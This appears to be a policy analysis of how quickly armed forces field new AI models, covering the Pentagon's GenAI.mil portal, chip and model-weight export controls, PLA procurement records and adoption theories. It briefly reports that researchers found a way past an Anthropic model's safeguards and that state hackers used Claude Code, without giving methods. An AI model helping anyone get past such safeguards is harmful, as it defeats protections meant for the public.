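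Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal judge ruled that the designation was unlawful. SecureWorld (2026) noted that the ruling might allow Claude to return, but GenAI.mil still lacked it when ChatGPT and Grok opened there a few days later, and there was no set date for fielding Anthropic's models on the site.

The dispute is over who decides the limits. A commander doesn't want to discover during a crisis that a supplier's policy forbids a lawful operation. Anthropic would have had to rely on the government's reading of the law in two areas where it wanted a firm prohibition. The department was willing to accept some limits from other suppliers. In March OpenAI agreed to deploy models on classified networks while keeping three "red lines" on their use, according to ExecutiveGov. The exact wording of the limits, or the parties' trust in each other, may therefore have mattered as much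 as whether there were limits at all.

Replacing a model takes much more work when it is embedded in another system. A GenAI.mil user can simply choose a different chatbot, but an embedded model receives its instructions from other software, which then acts on the answers. Engineers have to connect the new model, rewrite the instructions tuned for the old one, and check that the software can still parse the replies. They also have to repeat the performance tests, since two models with similar average scores can fail on different cases. The changed system may also need a new authorisation. Modular architecture makes it easier to connect the new model but does little to shorten the other steps.

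*New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) noted on 27 April, two months after the designation, that the Pentagon was still moving to replace Anthropic. The department has since presented its choice of several suppliers as protection against depending on one. However, every supplier adds models to test. Three suppliers that each release a model every two months produce eighteen a year, or about one every twenty days.

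### User numbers and military effect

The department's main evidence of success is the number of people who use GenAI.mil. In June, its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said the department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025; by the time he spoke, GenAI.mil alone had 1.5 million (DefenseScoop (2026)). The site's total reached almost 1.7 million by 2 July (Kelley (2026)) and was only slightly higher at the end of August. In September, Graham (2026) reported a jump to more than 2 million users in one week. The jump followed the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok, which suggests that the new models, or the publicity around them, attracted people who had not used Gemini.

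Many of these users do little with the site. By late May, 1.3 million people had sent about 57 million prompts, according to figures in CDO Magazine (2026), an average of 44 each since December, or roughly two a week. Staff had built more than 100,000 AI agents by April, but the department counted only about 870,000 agent sessions by May, fewer than nine per agent.

Most of the reported benefits concern office work. A laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency used AI to cut the time to draft statements of work from weeks to hours. According to Fortune (2026), Michael said AI could reduce the work on one annual report to Congress from 200 hours to five. The department had to write about 1,400 such reports in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on each, it would save 273,000 hours a year, the work of fewer than 140 full-time employees in an organisation of three million.

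The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, according to congressional testimony cited by SecureWorld. Such an order normally takes a larger staff six to nine months. Faster planning could matter a great deal in a war, but this was an exercise, and the time saved doesn't show whether the order was as good as one written without AI.

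All these examples date from before GenAI.mil added ChatGPT and Grok, when it offered only Gemini, in versions at least several weeks old. Much of the gain evidently came from having a capable model at all. A 30-day limit probably adds little for drafting reports, but it could add much more in cyber operations, where a single release such as Claude Mythos Preview brought abilities that earlier models lacked.

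GenAI.mil is also weak evidence of how quickly AI reaches combat units. Officials from OpenAI and the department told Nextgov that they don't want to use the site's models in combat. OpenAI also considers ChatGPT a poor fit for combat because it needs a good connection and a lot of computing power. The department is looking for other combat tools, which could take much more or less time to field.

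User counts also become less reliable as evidence when funding depends on them. Hegseth ordered officials to base future funding mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects their missions. Usage is far easier to count than effect on a mission, so a programme manager who wants to keep a budget has a reason to promote logins, whether or not they help anyone.

### Speed against testing

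Supporters of the 30-day rule can point to real risks in waiting. Staff who lack an approved model may put sensitive information into a commercial chatbot. Old models also have weaknesses that have been fixed in newer ones, so delaying a new model for safety can leave people using a less reliable one. A fixed target makes slow approval visible, and the procurement criterion gives developers a reason to prepare the government version before the public release. The department's top AI officer has gone further and described calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament", Graham reported.

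Critics worry that the department will field models before it knows how they behave. Impact Level 5 sets security requirements for the environment that stores and processes data. It lets staff use a model with certain sensitive information, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* (2026), but a secure model can still give wrong answers. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the department's Grok contract in September 2025, citing the chatbot's antisemitic answers and xAI's access to sensitive data. The security accreditation resolves only part of her objection about data access and does not address the chatbot's answers.

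Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity", by which he meant truthful answers without ideological tuning, but he set no minimum standard for how reliably a model must perform a military task. His preference for speed is easy to defend for a tool that drafts travel forms, because a person can correct its mistakes, but much harder to defend for one that helps choose targets. The memorandum applies the same ranking of risks to both.

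Continuous benchmarking could reduce the conflict between speed and testing. The department would keep a permanent set of realistic tasks instead of designing a new evaluation after each release. It would run every new version on these tasks and compare the results with those of the version in use. It would also sample the model's work after deployment and withdraw a version that did worse than expected. The department would have to keep some of the tasks secret from developers.

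The size of such a test depends on how rare a dangerous error must be. If a model completes n independent trials without a serious error, its true error rate p is below about

p = 3/n

with 95% confidence, because a model with that error rate would pass all n trials only 5% of the time. To show that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean trials, and to show that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Software can score simple answers overnight. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each one, 3,000 trials take 500 hours, which three full-time reviewers could finish in just over four weeks.

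A well-prepared department could therefore properly test a drafting or translation tool, and perhaps some analytical tools, within 30 days. It could not do so for a system whose users need to train with it in field exercises, where each trial takes days and involves many people. Such a system also has to be tested with its operators, because they may trust a new model too much or too little. The department could still prepare the benchmarks, interfaces and security environment for these systems in advance, then field the new model once the remaining trials are finished.

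## Export controls on AI chips and model weights

A military that copies or downloads a model still needs chips to run it. The United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. These controls can slow the training of new frontier models, which takes thousands of chips. But they do little to stop a military unit from running a model that someone else has trained, because ten chips can be enough.

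### How much hardware each use needs

Training a language model takes roughly

C = 6·N·D

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it learns from. With 100 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, C is 1.8 × 10²⁵. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, so 10,000 H100s would need about seven weeks and 750 would need nearly two years. The chips also exchange results constantly, so they have to be in one data centre or in several with very fast links.

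Running a trained model takes far fewer chips. The number is

(P·b + K) / m,

rounded up. P·b is the memory for the weights (parameters times bytes per parameter), K is the working memory for conversations in progress, and m is the memory of one chip. The table applies this to the 753 billion parameters of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, leaving out K and assuming 80-gigabyte chips.

| Bytes per parameter | Memory for GLM-5.3's weights | Chips |
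|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,506 GB | 19 |
| 1 | 753 GB | 10 |
| 0.5 | 377 GB | 5 |

Using fewer bytes per parameter makes a model somewhat less accurate. At one byte, ten chips leave only 47 gigabytes for conversations, so a unit would more likely use two standard servers with eight chips each. It could also rent three of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each and can together hold the one-byte version. In late November 2026 a B300 cost $7.19 an hour to rent, according to The Business Times, so three would cost about $520 a day.

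A model needs more chips to serve more people, because each copy can handle only a limited number of requests at a time. Suppose a ten-chip copy can serve 50 people at once. An intelligence unit with 50 analysts then needs ten chips, while a platform with 30,000 simultaneous users needs 6,000. Commercial services are larger still. Z.ai said its smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, with 300 billion parameters, runs on 100,000 Chinese chips, according to a Chinese state news portal's *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026). Four 80-gigabyte chips could hold that model at one byte per parameter, so nearly all the chips are there to handle the volume of requests.

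Small models need little hardware. At half a byte per parameter, a version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes of memory and fits on a single gaming graphics card. The networks that guide drones are even smaller, and Russia has kept obtaining Nvidia's Jetson Orin computers to run them despite sanctions.

### American chips in PLA records

The US Commerce Department banned exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China in September 2022, but PLA units have continued to ask for them. McFaul and Bresnick analyzed thousands of AI-related procurement documents and found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. The units most often wanted to buy chips outright, but in July 2024 one sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, equal to about 1,140 processor cores running for a year, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia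 V100s or A100s. A year later, another request was for a server with H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100s, far more than it needed just to run the two models it named, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. At two bytes per parameter, the models together take 204 gigabytes, which fits on three chips. Fine-tuning needs more memory because the software stores several extra values for each parameter. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes for DeepSeek-70B, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes. The laboratory may therefore have planned to fine-tune that model for its work on electromagnetic and infrared signatures.

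Patent applications also show American chips in use. Over two years, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven other universities with a history of defence research filed 35 applications that cited A100s and 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a Reuters review carried by The Jerusalem Post. In June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering filed a patent application for a system, trained on A100s, that detects targets in satellite or aerial images.

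Reuters could not determine when the chips left the United States. The A100 went on sale in 2020, so Chinese institutions had about two years to buy it legally before the ban. Nvidia was only beginning to ship the H100 when the ban came, so a unit that wanted sixteen of them in 2025 was probably counting on a supplier that could evade the controls. The records also don't show whether suppliers delivered the chips, and McFaul and Bresnick could not estimate how many American chips the PLA uses. Many of the notices they read require domestic technology instead.

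Nvidia told Reuters that reselling small quantities of old chips "doesn't enable anything new or raise any national security concern". That is reasonable for training a frontier model, but a military unit needs only a small quantity to run one. The company also said that China has enough domestic chips for its military. If so, the controls do little to hinder the PLA. However, Zhu Qichao, a senior colonel who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that they affected the PLA's AI research "to some degree".

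### Controls on model weights

The US government first tried to control model weights directly in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced proprietary models, along with new limits on chips. The weight controls covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which would take 10,000 H100 chips more than nine months.

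The rule exempted models whose weights are public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this for leaving most open-source AI development outside the controls. But an American rule on publication wouldn't have stopped DeepSeek or Alibaba from publishing their weights. The control on proprietary weights probably wouldn't have changed much for the PLA either. American developers had no plans to send these weights to China, so the rule would mainly have affected which other countries they could store them in.

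On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration began to withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The control on model weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally removed it in November 2026.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), researchers had reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards, and the department cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so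 it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it ended the order, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) records.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. BIS had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the agency power over remote access. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the risk from foreign military intelligence had a factual basis but calls the worldwide licence requirement unprecedented.

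Some officials also suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. Companies campaigned against these measures, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Licensing the publication of weights could also conflict with constitutional protections for free speech. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system needs free-speech safeguards, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

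In October 2026, China proposed its own export restrictions on top-ranked foundation models and advanced AI agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). If the restrictions covered published weights, foreign militaries would lose access to new Chinese models while the PLA kept its access.

### Chip rules in late 2026

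Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced American chips abroad even when they couldn't import them. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that such chips were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. A rule in force since 19 November is meant to stop companies from getting around shipment limits this way (BIS, 2026).

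Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100's is about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

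Data centres that share work through a network count together. This makes it hard to train a large model by renting a little computing power at each of several sites, because the network links needed for training would probably put the sites under a single limit. The limit is low for a company training a frontier model, but it leaves plenty of room for a military unit that only wants to use one, since 750 H100s could run 75 copies of GLM-5.3 at ten chips each.

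The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned operations are exempt. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

The United States has both tightened and loosened its export controls. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a route for licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so six of them could hold the version of GLM-5.3 that needs ten H100s.

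The November rule seems to have affected the market quickly. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the rental price of a B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the company. If it released models at regular intervals, the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six or more. China's overall lag would grow by less if other Chinese developers released good models in between.

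### Z.ai on the Entity List

Z.ai is a useful test of the controls because American suppliers have needed a licence to sell to it since January 2025, when the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List. It still released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 that August, both among the best open-weight models of their time.

Critics can reasonably call the controls a failure. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee cite GLM-5.3's exploit-building as evidence that the assumed six-month American lead "no longer holds in critical areas of national security". Z.ai also appears to have found other hardware. *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026) describes GLM-5.2 as powered by Huawei chips, and the company said Chinese chips handled every request in GLM-5.3-Flash's public trial, according to *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox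 Alpha* (Yicai Global, 2026). The trial processed more than 60 trillion tokens, so Chinese chips can evidently serve a model at scale, though that doesn't show they can train the next frontier model as efficiently.

Supporters of the controls can argue that they kept Z.ai behind the best American developers by limiting the size of its models, even though they didn't stop it from making good ones. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.3, and limits on renting American chips could push its release into 2027. Those limits would matter little to a company with enough domestic chips. GLM-5.3 also still trailed the best American models, especially in long attacks.

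The second reading fits the evidence on large training runs better, but it doesn't explain GLM-5.3's advance in cyber skills. That advance came from fine-tuning an existing model, which chip controls hinder least. No one can observe how good Z.ai's models would have been without the controls. The effect of the November rule will also be hard to isolate, because American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* treats the two measures as a combined threat to Chinese developers.

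Scarce chips also encourage developers to get more from smaller models. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. If that claim holds up, the controls will have unintentionally encouraged capable models that are easier for military units to run because they are smaller.

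### Which routes the controls can slow

The controls affect the four routes to a new capability very differently.

| Control | Downloading an open-weight model | Using an account | Distillation | Building an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports | little effect | none | slows large projects | slows it |
| Limits on renting chips abroad | little effect | none | slows large projects | slows it |
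| Licences for proprietary weights | none | none | none | none |
| Licences for access to models | none | can stop it | can stop it if enforced | none |

Licences for proprietary weights would affect only the sale, transfer or storage of the files abroad, and wouldn't stop theft. Licences for access to the models could do more, but customers in China already use resellers to get around Anthropic's ban. The June order avoided that problem only because Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans who were using the models for defence.

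Chip controls affect the PLA mainly through the companies that supply its models. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing those companies will also slow the PLA. Their argument is convincing for capabilities that require a new frontier model, but less so for document work, translation or repeated fine-tuning of a model the PLA already has.

These controls cannot stop a unit from downloading published weights and running them on chips it already owns. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still reduce the risks if they are applied at the right points. For the most capable models, the best remaining time to apply them is before publication, while a developer still needs thousands of chips for training.

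## Why some armed forces field new models faster than others

A model's intended task explains more of the fielding delay than the country using it does. Delays differ more within the Chinese and US militaries than between them. A PLA hospital authorised a version of DeepSeek's R1 within about two months of its release, while another part of the PLA was still seeking servers for a command system after a year. The US defence department fielded Gemini 3.1 Pro in about eight weeks but took five to six months to field GPT-5.4.

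### The cases side by side

In the table, "access" is the date when a military, a rival state or one of their suppliers could first use the model or an equal one. "By" marks the latest possible date, and a blank cell means no date is public or the step doesn't apply.

| Model or capability | Release | First access | First military adaptation | First procurement notice | First observed use | Strength of evidence |
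|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 2020 | 2020 | | | May 2025, Russian V2U drone | strong for the drone, weaker for the model inside it |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | by June 2024 | by June 2024 | | | weak: patent application, later a paper |
| Llama | February 2023 | by October 2023 | by June 2024 | | | weak: supplier's claim, later a paper |
| Machine vision on Russia's Lancet-3 | mid to late 2023 | | March 2024, Ukraine | 2024 (purchase) | by March 2025, Ukraine | moderate: demonstration and interviews |
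| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | same day | February 2025 | February 2025 | March 2025, PLA hospital | moderate for medical use, none for combat |
| Claude Code | February 2025 | by September 2025 | | | September 2025, Chinese state hackers | strong for the use, none for a PLA link |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | by April 2026 (preview) | | | April 2026, US staff | strong: official announcements |
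| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 31 August 2026 | | | September 2026, US staff | strong for availability |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | about the end of August 2026, through GLM-5.3 | | | | strong for access, none for military use |

Where the table gives a firm date, armed forces got access to a new model between a day and about six months after its release. Models with published weights were available immediately. Use came later and is less well documented. No public record shows the PLA using a command, cyber or drone system built on any of these models.

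As the GPT-3.5 row shows, a date can depend heavily on which documents researchers find. PLA Unit 96941 published its paper on the model in 2025. But Recorded Future found a patent application from June 2024 in which the Academy of Military Science's War Research Institute discussed using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 service to fine-tune a model. The fine-tuned model would turn online reports of political and economic events into data for strategic analysis.

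The longest interval, five years for YOLOv5, is a poor measure of Russia's ability to adopt a model. Russian forces had no pressing reason to put YOLOv5 on a small attack drone until jamming in Ukraine made radio control unreliable. An adoption window can therefore include years in which a military had little need for the capability.

### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. His adoption-capacity theory implies that a cheap innovation that fits existing routines will spread widely, while an expensive and disruptive one will stay with a few states.

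Funding explains little about which militaries used a language model first. R1's weights are free, and the US military, the world's best funded, was slow to offer GPT-5.4. Money matters more for operating at scale, which requires large computing clusters or drone factories.

Organisation better explains why some armed forces field new models faster. The same department paid for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 and provided them to the same staff through the same website. The main difference was that Google's service was already running there and OpenAI's was not. The PLA's experience with DeepSeek also fits this explanation. A hospital can keep its routines when a model suggests treatment plans, because a doctor still makes the decision. A command system changes which officers see information first and how long they have to decide.

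However, organisational capacity is hard to measure independently of its results. An analyst who calls a military adaptable because it adopted something quickly cannot then use adaptability to explain the speed. Andrea and Mauro Gilli raised a related objection to Horowitz's work on terrorist groups and suicide bombing, which used a group's age to measure its flexibility. In an exchange on the scholarly forum H-Diplo, they argued that size was a better guide. Neither measure does much to distinguish the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces, which are all old and very large.

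A better test would compare units by how well they had prepared before a model came out, such as by getting servers approved and training users. If Horowitz is right, the better-prepared units should field the model sooner. No military has published such a comparison.

### Copying a file and copying a fighter jet

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) ask why spying and globalisation haven't given China weapons as good as America's. They argue that copying is worthwhile only if the imitator has the laboratories, factories and skills to use a foreign design, which they call absorptive capacity, and if the innovator's know-how spreads before the weapon becomes obsolete.

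Both conditions held in the early twentieth century. Germany soon built battleships to match Britain's *Dreadnought*. Japan's navy sailed mostly British-built warships in 1905, but by 1913 it had commissioned two that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

Modern weapons are much harder to copy than older ones because they have so many parts that must work together. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. Much of the knowledge needed to build one is tacit, meaning engineers acquire it by designing and testing and can't fully write it down. Even good espionage may not be enough. Soviet agents learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines couldn't cut metal precisely enough to reproduce them.

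This argument mostly doesn't apply to a trained model's weights. The developers may have relied on years of tacit knowledge, but someone who has none of it can still use the file. Every copy is identical, and making one requires no special machinery, which is why the access times in the table are so short. The argument still applies to building the next model, because someone who downloads the weights of GLM-5.3 can't learn from them how Z.ai trained it.

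The Gillis' argument also applies once a military connects the model to other equipment. A system with n parts has

n(n − 1)/2

pairs of parts that might conflict. A hospital assistant made up of a model, a records database and a screen has 3 pairs. A command system that joins forty sensors, databases and weapons has 780. Real systems have fewer conflicts than this, since many parts never exchange data, but the number of possible faults still grows much faster than the number of parts. If engineers later replace the model in the larger system, they disturb at most 39 of the 780 pairs, so the second model is easier to fit than the first.

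The Gillis' claims about drones have held up only in part. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016) called concerns about the spread of drones "significantly exaggerated". A short version for *The Diplomat*, *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare* (2016), argued that drones need a costly supporting architecture and people experienced in coordinating many advanced platforms. Russian volunteers designed the cheap Molniya drone despite these requirements, and terminal guidance removes the need for part of the architecture. But industrial limits still mattered when Ukraine tried to match Russia's output of fibre-optic drones.

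### First use and wide use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that general-purpose technologies favour the country that adopts them most widely, even if another country invented them. Such technologies, which include electricity, have many uses, keep improving and need matching changes in other equipment and in working habits.

In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) expect a general-purpose technology to help armed forces in many small ways, to take decades to do so, and to raise military power partly by making factories more productive. They also expect it to favour militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry for engineers, equipment and standards.

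Ding and Dafoe's main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. Russia was a pioneer of electronic warfare, jamming Japanese naval radio in 1904, but it had no leading electrical companies and few electricians. When Germany destroyed a Russian force at Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans had detailed knowledge of Russian marching orders. Yet Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, which required only a small group of specialists. Since the same state did well in one technology and badly in the other, general poverty or a conservative military culture can't easily explain the difference. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that this is still a single case.

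Russia's use of AI looks similar. Ding and Dafoe cite a 2021 judgement that its AI start-ups and researchers "barely register" internationally, but in 2025 Russian forces were flying one of the most autonomous drones in the war. A few skilled teams can produce a good drone, just as they could a good submarine. A shared data system like Ukraine's Delta has to work across many units, and Russian forces still lacked one in mid-2025.

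Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz about how AI will affect the balance of power. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz also compares AI to electricity, but he expects it to spread quickly and narrow military gaps if companies keep leading its development and military uses stay close to civilian ones. He adds that the cost of computing might exclude poorer countries from the most advanced systems. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying one dynamo does not mean a military has adopted electricity.

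The short access times support Horowitz's view. The many blank cells for use are consistent with Ding and Dafoe's view, and a hospital running R1 may be only an isolated early use, as a single dynamo was in the early years of electricity. In October 2025 Cheung and Lau still described the adoption of DeepSeek in China's military and police as "nascent", although some pilot projects had begun.

Ding and Dafoe write that AI's long gestation could last until around the 2050s if it follows the same course as electricity, but the wait may be shorter. Radio also spread slowly. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and 26 years later the Royal Navy had what Ding and Dafoe call a "patchy global network". GenAI.mil reached more than 2 million of the US defence department's 3 million personnel within about ten months of opening. It could spread that quickly because staff already had computers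 and network connections, whereas electrification had needed new generators and wiring. Ding and Dafoe also note evidence that large productivity gains have come sooner with newer technologies. But most early GenAI.mil users sent few prompts, so they had probably changed little about how they worked.

It isn't clear whether the theory favours China or the United States. Ding and Dafoe think a large supply of ordinary AI engineers matters more than a few star researchers. According to an essay in China Leadership Monitor, China has an "AI implementation gap", partly because of a shortage of skilled practitioners and the limited spread of earlier information technology. Ding and Dafoe, relying on a 2013 book, also describe weak links between China's military and its civilian technology companies.

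The PLA's links with companies outside the traditional defence industry now look stronger. CSET found that these companies play a substantial part in supplying its AI, though newer and smaller ones still face barriers. One barrier, Probasco and colleagues report, is that many PLA notices require bidders to have operated for at least three years. This rule would have excluded DeepSeek, founded in 2023, for most of the period in which the PLA first sought its models. Open weights lessen the rule's effect, because an older company can install a newcomer's model and bid in its own name.

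### Where AI models depart from the theories

All three theories are based on technologies that stayed useful for years once a military had mastered them. A leading AI model may have a successor within two months, but a military keeps its ability to install, test and use each new version. Organisation should therefore matter even more with AI than it did with battleships or radio.

The theories also assume that an adopter keeps what it adopts. That is true of downloaded model weights, but armed forces that use a model through an account can lose access suddenly. The provider can close the account, or the government can order its forces to stop using the supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Countries that import weapons face a milder version of this risk when they depend on a foreign maker for spare parts.

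AI may also lower the barrier the Gillis describe. A model can write the software that connects it to a database, draft its own test questions or explain an unfamiliar system to a new engineer. If it does these jobs well, a military needs less expertise of its own to absorb the technology. No public case shows how much time this saves an armed force. A model also can't supply secret data it has never seen.

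Data, trained users and doctrine remain hard to copy. Ukraine lets allies train models on its combat footage but not take the footage away. Doctrine, the accepted way of fighting, can be even slower to change. The US Navy could have begun integrating radio in 1899, but it took about fifteen years because senior officers feared losing authority aboard their own ships. An officer today may feel the same about a model that recommends targets. Armed forces can still learn some things from rivals. Recorded Future found PLA researchers studying how American forces use generative AI, probably to adopt their best practices, though retraining a headquarters to follow a practice is much harder than reading about it.

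### How selection distorts the sample

China's procurement notices make it unusually easy to see what the PLA wants to buy. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. However, all were unclassified, none were for a major weapons system, and many were meant to attract companies that had not worked with the PLA before. The PLA presumably buys its most sensitive systems from established suppliers without a public notice. The sample therefore overrepresents small experiments with commercial technology, where one would expect to find open-weight models.

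This collection is also skewed because its definition of an AI-related document excludes medical systems. The best-documented PLA use of R1 is in a hospital, so the collection would tend to leave out the kind of adoption that moved fastest.

Many notices gave suppliers three to six months from signing a contract to finish the work. If the DeepSeek notices from the spring of 2025 had similar deadlines, some of those systems should have been ready by early 2026. The lack of public evidence that anyone uses them could mean that the projects failed or ran late, or that the PLA does not disclose successful systems.

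Outsiders have few ways to check the procurement evidence. The notices that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and their report does not cite individual documents. Reuters said in a Taipei Times article (2025) that it could not verify all the tenders behind Cheung and Lau's study. If the PLA stopped publishing notices, it would appear to lose interest in new models even if its purchases continued to grow.

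Adoption of recent models also looks faster than it is, because slow adopters haven't finished yet. Suppose five units start work on the same model on the same day and take 2, 4, 8, 14 and 20 months to field it. After six months, only two have finished, and their average is 3 months, while the average for all five is 9.6 months. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends before every patient has recovered, so they record each unfinished case as "longer than" the time observed. The weights for GLM-5.3 came out around the end of August 2026, so by early December nobody could have observed a delay of more than about three months.

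Secrecy has the opposite effect on dates, and it hides some countries' systems more than others'. The American government publicises GenAI.mil, and Ukraine publishes what it finds in Russian wreckage but has good reason to conceal its own newest systems. The table omits Israel's well-known decision-support systems, Lavender and Gospel, because no public record links them to the release of a particular model. It covers the United States, China, Russia and Ukraine, and the last two were at war with each other, so it is a poor guide to how fast a typical military adopts AI.

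## What a lead of a few months is worth in defence planning

A lead in AI models gives a military an advantage only while its forces use the better model and the rival's forces have nothing equal. How long that lasts depends on the capability lag g, the military's own fielding delay a and the rival's fielding delay b. Suppose a company releases a model at time 0. Its own country's forces begin to use it at time a. The rival's companies release an equal model at time g, and the rival's forces begin to use it at time g + b. The fielded lead is therefore

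g + b − a.

### The lead in months

Most measurements from 2026 put g between four and eight months. Setting a to 1 matches the Pentagon's 30-day aim, and setting it to 7 roughly matches the time the Pentagon took to add ChatGPT to its staff website. Setting b to 6 is an assumption, because nobody has measured how long the PLA usually takes. Public records suggest that the PLA took about two months for a hospital assistant and more than a year for a command system.

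| Capability lag (g) | Own fielding delay (a) | Rival's fielding delay (b, assumed) | Fielded lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 6 months | 9 months |
| 8 months | 1 month | 6 months | 13 months |
| 4 months | 7 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 8 months | 7 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| 0 (both use the same open-weight model) | 1 month | 6 months | 5 months |
| 0 (both use the same open-weight model) | 7 months | 6 months | −1 month |

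When both sides download the same model, the side that adopts it faster leads, wherever it was built. A military that takes seven months to adopt a model built in its own country would still be a month behind a rival that takes six.

A slow buyer can also lose a lead that its industry holds. In the third row, the lead is three months only because the rival is assumed to take six months to field its model. If the rival took two months, as the PLA hospital did with DeepSeek's R1, the slow buyer would be a month behind. Something close to this happened with GPT-5.4. A Chinese open-weight model matched it on one index eleven weeks before the Pentagon offered it, so a rival with a two-month delay would have fielded an equal model at about the same time.

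Fielding a model a month sooner adds as much to the lead as lengthening a rival's capability lag by a month. Governments can lengthen that lag only indirectly, through measures such as export controls, but they largely control how long their own fielding takes.

These estimates are rough, and their errors combine. If each of the three values has a standard deviation of two months and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the lead is √(2² + 2² + 2²), or about 3.5 months. An expected lead of three months would then have about a one in five chance of being no lead at all.

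The formula also assumes that the rival waits for its own industry to catch up. If the rival steals the weights or gets an account, it doesn't have to wait, and g falls to zero. g must also be measured on the military task in question, because a model that matches another on office work may still trail it by many months in long cyber operations.

### Passing and lasting advantages

Some benefits of a better model end when the rival catches up. For example, a headquarters with a better AI assistant can write orders faster than its opponent, but only until the opponent has an equally good one. The total benefit is roughly the monthly advantage multiplied by the length of the lead in months.

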